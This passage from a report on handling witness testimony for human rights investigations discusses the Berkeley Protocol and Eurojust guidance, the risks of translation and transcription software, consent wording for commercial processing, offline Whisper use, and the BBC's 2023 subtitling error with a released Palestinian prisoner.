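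Cheap transcription makes the problem of excessive detail worse. A group that planned to take a general outline can easily end up with a 40-page transcript in the first person, full of dates and distances that nobody has checked. The transcript will look very much like a witness statement to anyone who finds it later.

The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), from the UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the University of California, Berkeley, covers software in more detail. It applies to public online material, such as the Telegram posts in Mnemonic's archive, and not to information that investigators get by talking to people, but its rules are still useful for interviews. Under the protocol, investigators should record the software they use, document every file conversion, and keep a chain of custody, a record of everyone who has held or handled an item. They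 or the software's developers must also be able to explain any automated process in court.

Read strictly, that last requirement would exclude neural translation. A more practical reading is that the group must be able to explain what it put into the program, which version it used and how a person checked the result.

The table compares the main requirements of both documents with what software can do.

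| Requirement | How software can meet it | How software can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original unaltered | It can work from a copy | Cleaning up the sound on the only copy would alter the evidence |
| Record each tool and conversion | It can log its own version and settings | A web service may switch to a new model without telling the user |
| Use vetted interpreters who keep to the person's exact words | It has no relatives or enemies in the village | It may add or drop a sentence without warning |
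| Clarify unclear words, especially about sexual violence | It can flag words with several meanings | After the interview, it is too late to ask the witness |
| Read the summary back to the person | It can produce a spoken version quickly | A program that translates its own output back may hide its first mistake |
| Avoid repeated interviews | Staff can translate a recording again without troubling the witness | Errors create contradictions that someone will want to ask her about |
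| Keep sensitive material offline | A model on the group's own computer needs no connection | A commercial web service does |

Using translation software also doesn't fully remove the need to record who interpreted. Eurojust wants groups to warn interpreters that a court may learn of their involvement. If an interpreter worked in the room and a program translated the recording later, the file should name both. Otherwise a lawyer who finds a mistake won't know whether to question the interpreter or test the program.

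### Confidentiality and consent

When a group uses a commercial transcription service, it sends the recording of the witness to a company's computers. Encryption protects the recording on the way, but ordinary services have to decrypt it to transcribe it. The company's terms determine how long it keeps a copy, who may look at it, and whether it may be used for training. Koenecke and colleagues opted out of data collection and storage at every service they used, including those of OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Microsoft. A group can look for the same option, but has to trust the company to honour it.

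OHCHR warns that companies may give in to government pressure for private information, and that free tools may make money by selling users' data. The risk from government pressure is especially serious if the witness is accusing a government that has power over the company. OHCHR suggests asking who owns a tool, whether anyone independent has audited it, where it stores data, and who can see that data.

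Removing names protects a witness even less in a recording than in a text, because people who know her may recognise her voice.

Eurojust expects consent to be informed, voluntary, explicit and up to date. Its model form covers the interview, the sharing of information with the ICC prosecutor or national authorities, and the possibility that a court will disclose the witness's identity to the parties. The form has a space for limitations but doesn't mention software. A witness may well agree to let a prosecutor hear her story without expecting a technology company to receive it first.

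She can also withdraw her consent to share information with the authorities until the group has actually shared it. If a company already has a copy, the group can delete its own and ask the company to do the same, but it may have no way to check. It should explain this before the interview. A suitable addition to the form might read as follows (the wording is invented):

> I agree to let a computer program turn my recording into text and translate it. The program runs on [the organisation's own computer / the computers of (company), in (country)]. The company [keeps no copy / keeps a copy for (number) days]. A person who knows my language will check the text before anyone presents it as my words. I can refuse the use of this program and still give my account.

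Someone has to explain this in the witness's language. A machine translation of the form is a poor way to do it unless a bilingual person has checked it, because an error could invalidate the consent. The last sentence matters because people who depend on a group for help may be afraid to refuse.

Running a model on the group's own computer avoids most of these disclosures. Whisper and Omnilingual ASR are open-source, so a group can run them offline and follow Eurojust's advice to keep sensitive information on encrypted devices that are not connected to the internet.

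Whisper can still produce sentences nobody said when it runs locally, but the group can make some repairs. The method of Aparin and colleagues changes numbers inside the model, which a customer of a web service normally can't do. A group without a powerful computer can use the small version, which produced less invented text than the large one on their test, though small models usually make more ordinary mistakes. Police or soldiers may still seize the laptop, so the group needs strong encryption and a copy somewhere safe.

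### The BBC's subtitles of a freed prisoner

Publishing a testimony creates another version of it, and a mistake in that version can follow the witness for years. On 25 November 2023, during the exchange of hostages and prisoners between Hamas and Israel, BBC News posted a clip of a Palestinian woman Israel had just released. In the subtitles, she said that nobody had helped the prisoners and "only Hamas cared".

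Respond Crisis Translation's *Respond in Al Jazeera* translates the clip very differently from the BBC. In its version, the speaker said that the Israelis had held the prisoners in the cold without electricity, used pepper spray on them and left them to die. Respond accused the BBC of an "egregious mistranslation" in a post that received more than 12 million views.

The BBC withdrew the clip and blamed an editing error. Mediaite's *BBC Updates Palestinian Prisoner Interview After Translation Error Controversy* reports that Marc Owen Jones, an academic in Qatar, found longer Al Jazeera footage in which the woman did say that she was proud of Hamas and loved them. The BBC had apparently put some of this praise under footage of her describing her treatment. Its corrected video included both her account of abuse and the praise.

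Neither account attributes the error to AI, and the BBC's explanation suggests that someone matched the wrong words to the pictures. Software could make a similar mistake by assigning a translation to the wrong minute of a recording. A reviewer who checked only whether the woman had said those words somewhere in the interview would miss the mistake, because the words would be genuine.

Respond was right to object to the subtitles, but according to Mediaite it also said that the original interview did not mention Hamas. The short clip did not, but the longer interview did. Someone who saw only Respond's post could conclude that the BBC had invented the praise, and someone who saw only the first subtitles might never learn about the pepper spray.

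If the woman later testified about the prison, a lawyer could use the first subtitles to argue that she cared more about praising Hamas than describing abuse. The lawyer could also ask why she hadn't mentioned the pepper spray, although she had. She would then have to defend English words she neither wrote nor approved. The subtitles could also endanger her, since appearing to support Hamas in public may attract the attention of the authorities who had imprisoned her.

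Eurojust asks groups to obtain consent and assess the risks before they publicise what someone has told them. A group that publishes a clip should have a bilingual person watch the final subtitled version. It should keep the full recording and publish the original words with timestamps beside the translation, so that people who speak the original language can check each subtitle against what was said at that moment.
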